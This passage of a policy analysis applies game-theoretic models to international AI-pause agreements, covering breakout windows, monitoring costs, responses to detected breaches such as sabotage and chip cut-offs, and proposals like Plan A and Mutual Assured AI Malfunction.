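| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breach, but both countries would do better by racing, which has a payoff of 1, than by paying for the inspections.

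The cost limit also explains why the parties can't make themselves safer just by spending more on monitoring. Even on the first day, if each country spent its entire gain of 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would cost each country about 5.2, which it could afford only if the unit cost fell from 27 to about 8.

Nothing ties these costs to real inspections. Their use is to show how the end date moves.

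| Unit cost of monitoring | Last workable month with no response delay | With a 1-month delay | With a 2-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| 27 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| 54 | Cannot start | Cannot start | Cannot start |

The calculation applies only up to month 31.8, the figure in the first row. A breach that began later could not succeed before Gan's 36-month pause ended on schedule.

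At the middle cost, each month the leader needs to restart its programme shortens the agreement by about four months. If restarting took more than 5.1 months, the agreement would never begin. After the nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, the United States needed nearly eight months to begin testing in the atmosphere.

An agreement that passes both tests can still fail, because mutual racing is also a stable outcome, as in the stag hunt. Each country must also expect the other to comply. Gan's game has no false alarms and leaves out discounting and the risk of a catastrophe before the game ends. With either discounting or that risk, late detection would deter violators less, so the parties would need more monitoring. But the game also covers only one round of decisions, and repeated rounds could help compliance.

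### How fast is compute really growing?

When Gan varies one assumption at a time, compute growth and the cost of monitoring change the last workable date the most. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, that date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The speed of AI progress without a pause has little effect. Gan assumes that AI would take 18 months to go from doing all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly every intellectual task. Doubling that to 36 months moves the last workable date only to month 19.1.

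Computing power that doubles every six months quadruples each year, which is at the fast end of recent estimates. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing power grew about that quickly, but that the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. According to Epoch AI's chip data, capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth may be slowing, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024.

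Gan doesn't publish a result for the nine-month growth rate. Solving the paper's equations for that rate, with the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, puts the last workable date at about month 27. Slower growth thus delays the deadline by eight months, but only stopping compute growth would remove it, by keeping the window at 12 months.

These figures cover the world or one American company, while the window in the example depends on the compute of the country that might cheat. China's compute could grow faster or more slowly, depending on export controls and its own chip factories. A pause might also change the rate, because companies buy chips partly to train the next generation of models and might buy fewer if nobody could train one. Gan treats the growth of compute as given but acknowledges that a pause could affect investment.

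### A larger gain with the same window

The monitoring condition allows the size of the gain to change without changing its speed. Gan doesn't run this comparison. The table below applies the paper's formulas, varying only T and holding C at 2.5, R at 1, the unit cost at 27 and the window at 12 months.

| T | Chance of detection needed | Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable window |
|---|---|---|---|
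| 3.2 | 32% | 0.9 | 6.9 months |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2 | 17.7 months |
| 10 | 83% | 4.0 | 32 months |
| 50 | 97% | 7.8 | 63 months |

With T at 5, the agreement would need a window of about 17.7 months but has only 12, so it cannot start. With a 12-month window, it cannot start if T exceeds about 3.9. If T stays at 3.2, it cannot start if the window is shorter than 6.9 months. In this example, a moderate increase in either the size or the speed of the gain is enough to prevent an agreement.

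For very large gains, speed matters more than size. Raising T from 10 to 19 doubles T − R, the violator's loss if caught, but increases the monitoring needed by only 39%, while halving the window increases it by 100%. Each extra unit of monitoring reduces the chance of escape by a constant proportion, so a fairly small increase is enough to deter a larger gain. Size matters more in the formula based on Fearon's model, because the violator collects its gain throughout the detection lag. Doubling a large gain there roughly halves the lag that an agreement can tolerate.

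Raising T alone also assumes that the violator gains something it couldn't get by sharing or racing, but a bigger prize would often raise the other payoffs too. If strategic control were worth 6.25 instead of 4, T would again be 5, but C would rise to 3.5 and R to 1.7, because each country expects half of that control when they cooperate or race. The shortest workable window would then be 8.7 months, and the agreement could last for almost a year. A country's temptation depends on how much of the prize it could get only by cheating. This is one reason why agreements about AI wouldn't necessarily fail even if AI proved enormously valuable.

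The end date is also sensitive to other payoffs. If the leader could expect 55% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the last workable date would fall to month 10.8. At 60%, it would fall to month 2.9.

The level of danger has a less obvious effect on when cooperation works. Gan's payoffs assume milder risks than the simulation behind the catch-up times, in which racing from the start leads to catastrophe 80% of the time and a 36-month pause does so 2.3% of the time. With the simulation's risks, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because before month 6.1 the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race so likely to end in disaster. If racing carries a 28% risk instead, the agreement fails almost immediately because there is too little danger to prevent. The finding that the window shrinks holds in all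 these cases, but the figure of 18.9 months applies to only one set of inputs.

### Can safety research buy time?

An agreement could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors could check this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower matched the leader's pace through a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about 32%.

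Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs, which lowers it to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then offers a smaller gain over compliance, and each country will pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5, even though the follower could still catch up just as fast. Checking the research would add to the cost of inspections, but the parties would still benefit if the unit cost rose by less than 27%.

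This result depends on the research making only cooperation safer. Gan assumes that the follower returns to its own safety programme after a breach, but it could still use what it learned during the pause to make its breakout safer too. The leader could do the same in a race. If the risks of breaching and racing also fell by 32%, T would rise to 3.5 and R to 1.4, and the same formulas would give a shortest workable window of 12.6 months, longer than any that the example allows. Assuming equal cuts is probably too pessimistic, since a hurried project would have less opportunity to apply what it knew. But safety research could shorten an agreement if it reduces the risk as much for a violator as for the parties that comply, so the gain of six or seven months is an upper estimate.

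### What overtaking would achieve

The definition of a breakout may be the weakest part of the example. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen level after 12 months. Yet in Gan's calibration the leader still wins the race, reaching AI that outperforms top experts at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts with three years of accumulated chips and needs less than four months to make progress that would have taken it 18 months at the beginning.

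Gan acknowledges that the follower's breakout isn't decisive in the sense of arriving first. The payoffs make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to sabotage the leader's project or win a war before the leader recovered. The model doesn't show that the follower could do this. If it couldn't, T would be lower and the follower would have less reason to cheat than the example suggests.

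The compute that rescues the leader would also make any later race faster, as AI Futures Project acknowledges. Forethought uses the project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that basis, a year of progress would take two weeks with 100 times as much compute. Gan's window shrinks much less, by about half as compute grows 16-fold, because much of the follower's catching up depends on diffusion, which extra chips don't accelerate. A country at the frontier relies entirely on its own research, which goes faster with more chips.

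Forethought also points to a second stockpile, of algorithms. If the agreement lets researchers keep inventing better methods but forbids anyone to use them, a violator could adopt them all at once. Gan avoids this by having both countries stop capability research completely. Under a pause that allowed some of this research, the follower would catch up sooner than in the published figures.

The example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. That is hard to justify, since the leader's chips multiply too. A secret programme by the leader might instead become decisive once it has made as much progress as it would have made in the first 12 months without a pause. In that case, it would need only seven months after a year of compliance and 3.9 months after two years, and the last workable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

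If only finishing first counts as decisive, the leader's breach still matters but the follower's does not. A leader that cheated on the first day would need 18 months to finish, but one that waited two years would need 6.5 months. At Gan's monitoring cost, the agreement would then last until month 22.8.

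## What can the other parties do once they detect a breach?

In Gan's example, timely detection deters a violator because the other country then restarts its own programme. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that people debating arms control paid too little attention to the response. In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), he argued that detection deters only if a response follows, and that a government will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

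Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished four consequences of a detected violation: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation to what it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. Restoration also deters poorly, because a violator gets ahead if it escapes notice and is no worse off than if it had never signed if it is caught. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted injured countries to show that they would go beyond restoration, even if that meant higher military spending and a fiercer arms race.

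Restarting an AI race is restoration in Iklé's sense, since it gives the violator R. It deters in Gan's example because R is well below C, but it would hardly deter a country that got little from the agreement. The chance of an effective response needed to deter a breach is

(T − C) / (T − payoff after the response)

The table keeps C at 2.5 and uses invented values for the payoff after the response, except for Gan's R of 1.

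| Payoff after the response | Chance needed if T = 3.2 | Chance needed if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (the violator hardly values the agreement) | 88% | 99% |
| 1 (the race resumes) | 32% | 83% |
| −10 (severe punishment) | 5% | 38% |

These percentages combine the chance of detection with the chance that the other parties act on it. If they would act only half the time, meeting a 32% requirement would take a 64% chance of timely detection, and no inspection system could meet an 83% requirement.

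### Four ways to respond

Nobody has yet used any of these responses to enforce an AI agreement, so the speeds below are rough judgements.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the responder | What the violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Weeks if teams and chips are ready, otherwise many months | Development spending and a more dangerous race | Its unopposed run, but not its head start |
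| Sanctions and chip cut-offs | Days to impose, months to hurt | Lost trade | Future chips, but not the ones it has |
| Sabotage | Days to months, depending on access gained beforehand | Retaliation and exposed spies | Time, and perhaps its newest model |
| Military attack | Hours to days once ordered | War, possibly nuclear | Buildings and chips, but not knowledge or hidden copies of models |

Cutting off chip supplies is a weak response to a fast breakout. Suppose a violator's compute doubles every six months and its breakout takes a year. If the other parties stop all chip deliveries after six months, the violator can still do about 80% of the computing it would otherwise have done that year. Even a cut-off on the first day would leave it with 46%. The threat is also weaker against a country that already faces export controls, because there is less trade left to cut off.

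Chips could instead be designed to stop working unless they periodically receive a valid digital signature, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes. The proposal was aimed at smuggled chips, but the same feature could switch off a violator's existing stock within days. Rivals would be very unlikely to let each other hold the key, so they would need to control it jointly and keep the violator from vetoing its own shutdown.

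A government can also try to cancel the violator's gain. When Russia breached the INF Treaty, the Carnegie Endowment (2014) recommended improving the tracking and interception of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe instead of retaliating in kind. This works best when the defender knows what the violator hopes to gain from the breach. A more capable AI could help its owner in many fields at once, so the other parties might not know which defence to build.

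Sanctions usually need a coalition, and countries that a violation doesn't threaten have little reason to join one. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. An AI breach that risked a global catastrophe would threaten more countries, though some might hope to share in the violator's success.

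### Would a country really restart the race?

After a finding, the injured country has to choose between joining the race (R) and waiting while the violator advances (S). *Agreements Have a Clock* derives the condition under which restarting is the better choice:

(chance of surviving a race) × (value of the control regained) > (extra development cost) + (extra risk of catastrophe) × (value of survival)

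In Gan's main example, a race has a 60% chance of ending without catastrophe. Restarting regains half of the strategic control, worth 2. It costs 0.6 more than waiting and raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, and survival itself is worth 1. So

0.6 × 2 = 1.2

0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

Restarting recovers more than it loses, so the threat to restart is credible. The margin is fairly thin, however. With the other values unchanged, the threat stops being credible once the risk from a race exceeds about 53%.

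At the 80% risk of catastrophe in the simulation behind Gan's catch-up times, the left side falls to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost alone. A country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting, and because the rival can work this out too, no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. Cooperation in that case therefore couldn't begin until month 6.1 of the pause, when safety research had made a race more survivable.

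Danger can therefore discourage a country from cheating and the others from responding if it does. Whether the first effect makes up for the second depends on which activity is dangerous. The next table uses Gan's payoffs with different levels of risk.

| Risk if one country advances | Risk if both race | Does an unanswered breach pay? | Is restarting worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Yes | Yes |
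| 20% | 70% | Yes | No |
| 40% | 55% | No | Yes |
| 40% | 80% | No | No |

The agreement is most at risk in the second row, where one careful project is fairly safe but a race is deadly. A violator could go ahead first and then rely on the others being too sensible to race. The threat to race isn't credible in the last row either, but neither country needs it, because advancing alone is already too dangerous to be worthwhile.

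But a violator can't be sure that its rival will be so sensible. In the second row R falls to 0.1, so a 23% chance that the others would detect the breach and restart anyway is enough to deter the violator. Governments sometimes retaliate out of anger or to protect their reputation, and a small chance of this is a stronger deterrent when the race would be worse. Still, an agreement that depends on a government's willingness to do something disastrous is fragile, and its members would have good reason to look for a way to stop the violator without joining the race.

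### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour sabotage. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens every other state, because the rival can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and they may all die if it loses control. They therefore expect states to disable such a project before it is finished, and believe this prospect will deter every state from attempting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

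They set out a ladder of escalation:

1. States spy on a rival's AI developers.
2. They secretly degrade training runs, steal model weights or make chips fail more often.
3. They openly attack data centres or power plants with cyberweapons, or delete code.
4. They physically attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. They attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

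An advantage of covert sabotage is that the victim may not know anyone interfered, because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

MAIM does not need a treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause as ineffective because each side would fear the other's secret work. But sabotage could also enforce an agreement by giving slower responses time to work. In the first timeline, the breach was found in month 10 and countermeasures would have taken effect in month 13, a month after breakout. If sabotage in month 11 delayed the violator by four months, breakout would move to month 16, after the countermeasures took effect.

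#### Would the threat deter anyone?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, raises much the same problem as Iklé. A state that defies the threat loses no more than the AI programme it would lose by giving in, so it may as well defy it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and might choose less provocative methods. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to delay a project, though they partly give up the claim that no one would start one. The RAND objection is somewhat weaker if an agreement is in place, because a violator would then also lose the benefits of mutual restraint, and the parties could let it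 keep its permitted AI for as long as it complied.

#### Can rivals see what to attack?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could follow the other's progress closely enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but counting them misses improvements in algorithms, which is why DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies could report it, or from any one of many separate laboratories. Spying also causes alarm, because an agent sent to check on a rival's model could steal it.

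American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is rushing to build superintelligence, or they might miss a real attempt. Either mistake could be disastrous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that their plan includes inspections to reduce it. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but under MAIM governments would launch attacks based on uncertain evidence, which makes each mistake more harmful.

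#### What would count as crossing the line?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the threshold, meaning AI systems carrying out AI research with no human involvement. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that this stage might last only days or weeks before it produced superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier threshold if necessary. They also argue that the threshold needn't be precise. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this threat even though the generals didn't define "sufficiently".

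That comparison is imperfect, because everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas research can be automated gradually. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, although people still directed the work, and it would be hard to name the day when their involvement stopped mattering. An agreement would help, because a training run above a negotiated limit is a breach whatever it leads to. Sabotage is also easier to justify as a response to a defined breach than as an attack on a lawful project that frightens a rival.

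#### Could the violator protect its data centres?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that hiding a major project underground would be impractical. Building there takes three to five times as long, cooling is difficult, and total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear attack.

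Spreading AI sites out may protect them from attack better than burying them. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection to strikes is strong if the violator openly races ahead using every declared data centre, but weaker if it runs a covert project at a few sites, though the other parties would first have to find them. Better methods for training across many sites would help the violator in both cases.

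#### Would sabotage stay limited?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so the rival would want to strike early. The first state would expect this and have reason to strike even earlier, which is the first-strike problem Powell described.

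Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that the race creates this pressure and that MAIM would channel it into agreed steps of escalation. A state could signal alarm with a minor disruption before it considered missiles, and both sides would have time to talk. They acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. The steps work only if the victim interprets each one as its rival intended. An attack on a power plant may look like the start of a war to the people left without electricity, and covert sabotage is not a clear signal because the victim may blame a fault.

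#### RAND's alternatives

Under Mazarr's proposed "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI development and make its society harder to harm. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would offer one country total control. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict the pace of progress.

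These proposals are mostly about managing without an agreement, but they could support one by making S less terrible, so governments would fear deception less. Parts of Mazarr's plan would make enforcement harder, though. He suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it, but inspectors need to be able to see that infrastructure. The promise not to attack in his plan would also rule out sabotage as a response to a breach, unless the parties made an exception. His plan is sensible if progress is as gradual as he expects, since a slow violation leaves time for gentler responses, but it would be less useful against a breakout that takes only months.

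### When the evidence is unclear

Gan's game has no false alarms, but real evidence of a breach would often be doubtful, and governments have made mistakes with such evidence before. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins known as "Yellow Rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts writes that the episode damaged American credibility in later disputes, and that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

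An alarm can be wrong more often than the check's false-alarm rate suggests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating, and a check raises the alarm 80% of the time if the rival is cheating and 5% of the time if it isn't. After one alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is only 46%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises the alarm, the chance rises to 93%.

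Now suppose that a government can't wait any longer. If v is the chance that the breach is real, and restarting would end the agreement for good, it does better to restart when

v × (R − S) > (1 − v) × (C − R)

The left side is what a party saves by responding to a real breach, and the right side is what it loses by responding when the rival has complied. With Gan's payoffs, it should be at least 79% sure of a breach before restarting. If being deceived were far worse, with S at −5, it should restart even when it is only 20% sure. At that threshold, four out of five restarts would destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping.

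A government that can restart quickly has more time to check the evidence before it responds. In the first timeline, evidence arrived in month 6 and the government had until month 9 to decide, which was long enough for a second inspection. If its response took one month instead of three, it would have until month 11. When preparations are slow, leaders have to choose between acting on a first alarm and acting too late.

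### Responding in steps

Some responses do little harm if the accused party is innocent, so governments can use them on weaker evidence. A first alarm might lead to a demand for an explanation and an urgent inspection. If the suspect refused, the others could suspend chip deliveries and recall their research teams. They could resume their own AI development once a second source confirmed the breach, and reserve sabotage for a project that was close to breakout. A refusal would be some evidence of a breach, though an innocent state might also refuse in order to protect military secrets, as Iraq did.

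The steps also have to fit into the time available. If four steps take a month each, the last one takes effect only after four months. That response delay is short enough when breakout takes twelve months, but in Gan's example the follower's catch-up time falls to 5.74 months after two years of compliance. The parties would need to drop steps or run several at once as the pause went on. A violator that knew the schedule could also stall at each stage by offering partial explanations while its project continued.

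#### Staying ready to restart

Parties can respond to a breach sooner if they keep teams together, reserve chips and prepare the software for new training runs. The United States learned the consequences of neglecting such preparations in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. But the same preparations would also help a party move faster if it openly broke the agreement.

Suppose restarting normally takes three months, and a breakout takes twelve months, starting with those three. Preparation shortens the restart by two months, whether or not the country plans to break out.

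| Who prepares | A's window to detect a breach by B | B's window to detect a breach by A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 − 3 = 9 months | 12 − 3 = 9 months |
| Only A | 12 − 1 = 11 months | 10 − 3 = 7 months |
| Both | 10 − 1 = 9 months | 10 − 1 = 9 months |

If only A prepares, B has two months less to detect a breach, even if A is preparing only as insurance, so B has reason to prepare too. Once both have prepared, each has exactly as long to detect a breach as it had at the start, and both have paid for the reserves. Preparation makes the agreement safer only if it speeds up a response more than it speeds up a breakout.

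If parties declared their reserves, the others could at least tell insurance from a secret plan. Inspectors could count the reserved chips and check that they stayed idle, and the agreement could treat undeclared preparations as a breach. The parties might also lock the chips so that they could train new models only after a confirmed finding of a breach by another party. That would delay an open dash without delaying a lawful response, if the lock worked and the parties could confirm findings quickly. As with any limit enforced by chips, a violator that had secretly learned to bypass the lock would get a head start.

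## Can spreading capabilities or changing the rules make the gain smaller?

The available responses to a breach are slow, risky or open to dispute, so an agreement would be safer if a breach gained the violator less. One way to reduce the gain is to keep every complying party close to the frontier. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026.

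### Plan A

The plan is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, explains the main steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate about 98.5% of existing ones. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can inspect. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

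Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train models under a capability ceiling. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting AI. Companies must publish their research but may keep their model weights private. In the mid-2030s the ceiling reaches about the level of the best human experts and stays there for about five years while researchers work on safety.

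A covert project gains little advantage in this world because everyone else already has strong AI and far more chips. The table illustrates this on an invented scale where everyone starts at 0. Under Plan A, declared projects gain 10 points a year until the ceiling stops rising in year 5, and a covert project gains 2 points a year. If governments had dismantled the chip industry instead, legal AI would stay at 0, and the covert project would gain only 1 point a year because it would have less published research to copy.

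| Year | Covert project under Plan A | Covert project after dismantling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 points behind | 5 points ahead |
| 10 | 30 points behind | 10 points ahead |

After dismantling, the violator progresses half as fast but still has the best AI in the world.

The AI Futures Project gave a similar example to the reader who had proposed dismantling the AI industry. By 2040, the economy has recovered and talks about restarting AI are going nowhere. A hidden project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030, and is a few years from automating AI research. The reader answered that the project would still need robots, drones and more chips before it could conquer anyone, and that others would see it building them. Under Plan A, those machines would already exist. The reader is right if an AI lead is dangerous only when its holder controls a lot of industry.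 If a clever enough system could do decisive damage without much industry, the hidden project would be dangerous under either plan, but would have fewer rivals after dismantling.

Plan A's protection also weakens while the ceiling stays fixed. In the example, the covert project is 40 points behind when the pause begins and would catch up after 20 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason the plan aims to finish the work within about a decade.

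#### The effects of public research

Publishing all research lowers T, because a violator can't build a lead from algorithms it has to share while it complies. It also makes research on algorithms less profitable. The AI Futures Project welcomes this because it wants progress to come mainly from chips, which are easier to count. A reader objected that companies would still want the advantage of using a discovery first. According to another reader, a co-author of the plan has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress will have to come from regulation.

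Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports publishing research so that people can learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. But publication would also help covert projects, including those in countries outside the agreement. The reader who raised the advantage of using a discovery first also worried that new techniques could add dangerous capabilities to models that anyone can already download. Publishing a method can't be undone, whereas governments can lower a capability ceiling after a mistake.

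#### Who would accept it?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

Under the payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that expected more than about two-thirds of strategic control after a race would refuse an agreement that divided control equally, because its gain from cooperating would no longer cover the cost of monitoring. Lowering T for both sides therefore isn't enough if an equal division also takes too much from the leader.

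A commenter on the plan raised a different problem, that an agreement could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to sign it. Another replied that losing the race would be even worse for those leaders, but this is persuasive only if they expect to lose.

### Similar rivals have less time

Gan's model seems to be evidence against keeping rivals close together. The follower in its main example relies mostly on copying, which slows as the gap closes. A follower with more chips relies less on copying, so it doesn't slow down as much. The table holds the lag fixed at six months and the unit cost of monitoring at 27.

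| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch up | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months | Cannot start |
| 100% (equal compute) | None | 4.4 months | Cannot start |

The follower in the first row is very weak. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so this follower's own research is no faster than that of a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at 32% of the leader's speed, so the agreement would last less than eight months.

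Deterring a follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At a unit cost of 27, that monitoring would cost each country about 2.35, more than the 1.5 each gains from cooperating. The agreement can start if the unit cost falls below about 17. According to Gan's formulas, halving the cost to 13.5 would make the agreement workable for about five months, and cutting it to 2.7 would make it workable for about 34. But if the leader needed a month to restart its programme, the 34 months would fall to 18.

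A longer lead can make up for the follower's extra compute. For the agreement to start at the original monitoring cost, the leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter.

#### Rivals with no lead between them

If both countries have the same capability when they pause, a violator moves ahead at once. If merely being ahead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter the breach. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of a programme's normal progress at full speed. With the original monitoring cost, the agreement can start only if a decisive lead is at least 6.89 months.

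| Decisive lead, in months of normal full-speed progress | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot start |
| 6 | Cannot start |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 22.8 |

Plan A's argument could help with this condition. If the other parties can use strong AI to defend themselves, a violator may need a lead of a year instead of a month. Spreading capabilities would then make an agreement between equals possible, even though each of them could move quickly. But if spreading capabilities gives everyone a powerful weapon without a defence, a short lead might still be decisive.

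### A hidden project or a whole country

The two arguments concern different kinds of cheating. Plan A compares a small hidden project with the much larger declared projects around it. In Gan's model, the violator secretly restarts its normal national programme, with all the chips that programme uses. Plan A's argument is stronger if inspectors can see what the declared chips are doing, because a secret breach would then have to rely on hidden chips. If inspectors can count the declared chips but can't tell what they are computing, a country could use its declared data centres for forbidden research, and Gan's short windows would apply.

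Even with good inspections, a party could still openly quit the agreement and race ahead. Suppose two equal rivals pause for five years, as in Plan A, while compute doubles every six months, and a decisive lead takes 12 months of normal progress. Extending Gan's formula to the end of that pause gives a response window of about 16 days. If compute doubled every nine months, the window would be about six weeks. Gan's pause begins at a lower level of capability than Plan A's, so these estimates are rough. They suggest that Plan A's growing stock of chips would protect it well against covert projects but would leave very little time to stop a party that openly quit.

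The AI Futures Project relies on "mutually assured chip destruction" to deal with this. Each side would keep its newest computers where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed. That could cut the response delay from months to days, which restarting a research programme probably couldn't do. Destroying the chips would also leave the violator with less. If T is 3.2, C is 2.5 and losing its chips leaves the violator with 0 instead of the usual race payoff of 1, a 22% chance of an effective response would be enough to deter a breach, down from 32%.

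The drawback is an incentive to strike first. A government that expected the agreement to fail could destroy its rival's data centres while keeping some of its own computers out of reach. This would bring back Powell's problem, in which waiting gives the other side the advantage.

If more parties are near the frontier, a violator would have to get ahead of all of them, so T should fall, and several could combine to stop it. But each is also a possible violator. If each party independently had a 2% chance of attempting a breakout in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 4% with two parties and 18% with ten. Adding parties makes the agreement safer only if it reduces each attempt's chance of success by a larger factor than it increases the number of attempts.

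### Other ways to reduce the temptation

The parties could combine any of these measures with Plan A or use them instead.

| Measure | Intended effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing benefits | Raises C for a party that might leave | The leader gives up income or access |
| Sharing knowledge | Lowers T by narrowing leads | Shortens breakout time and spreads dangerous abilities |
| A joint project | Lowers T by ending national frontier projects | Members give up control and still learn the methods |
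| Capping chip stocks | Lengthens breakout time | Less useful AI, and hidden chips matter more |
| Building defences | Lowers T and raises S | Expense, and some defences threaten other countries |

#### Benefits and knowledge

According to Astral Codex Ten, under Plan A other countries would accept the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. This resembles the bargain that Aschenbrenner took from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Plan A's offer works by raising C, so a party that leaves has more to lose.

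Benefit sharing can help most when one party gains much less than the other. In Gan's example, if the leader expected 60% of control after a race and the agreement divided control the same way, the agreement would be workable only until month 2.9, because the follower would gain too little from it. If the leader paid the follower 0.2 as long as both complied, the agreement would be workable until about month 13 by the same formulas. The leader's own payoff from complying would fall from 2.86 to 2.66 before monitoring costs, still well above the 1.24 it would get from racing.

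The payment deters a breach only if the leader can stop paying after a breach. A share of income is therefore a better incentive than a lump sum or a data centre that the follower keeps. But the follower might refuse to depend on income that the leader could cut off for other reasons.

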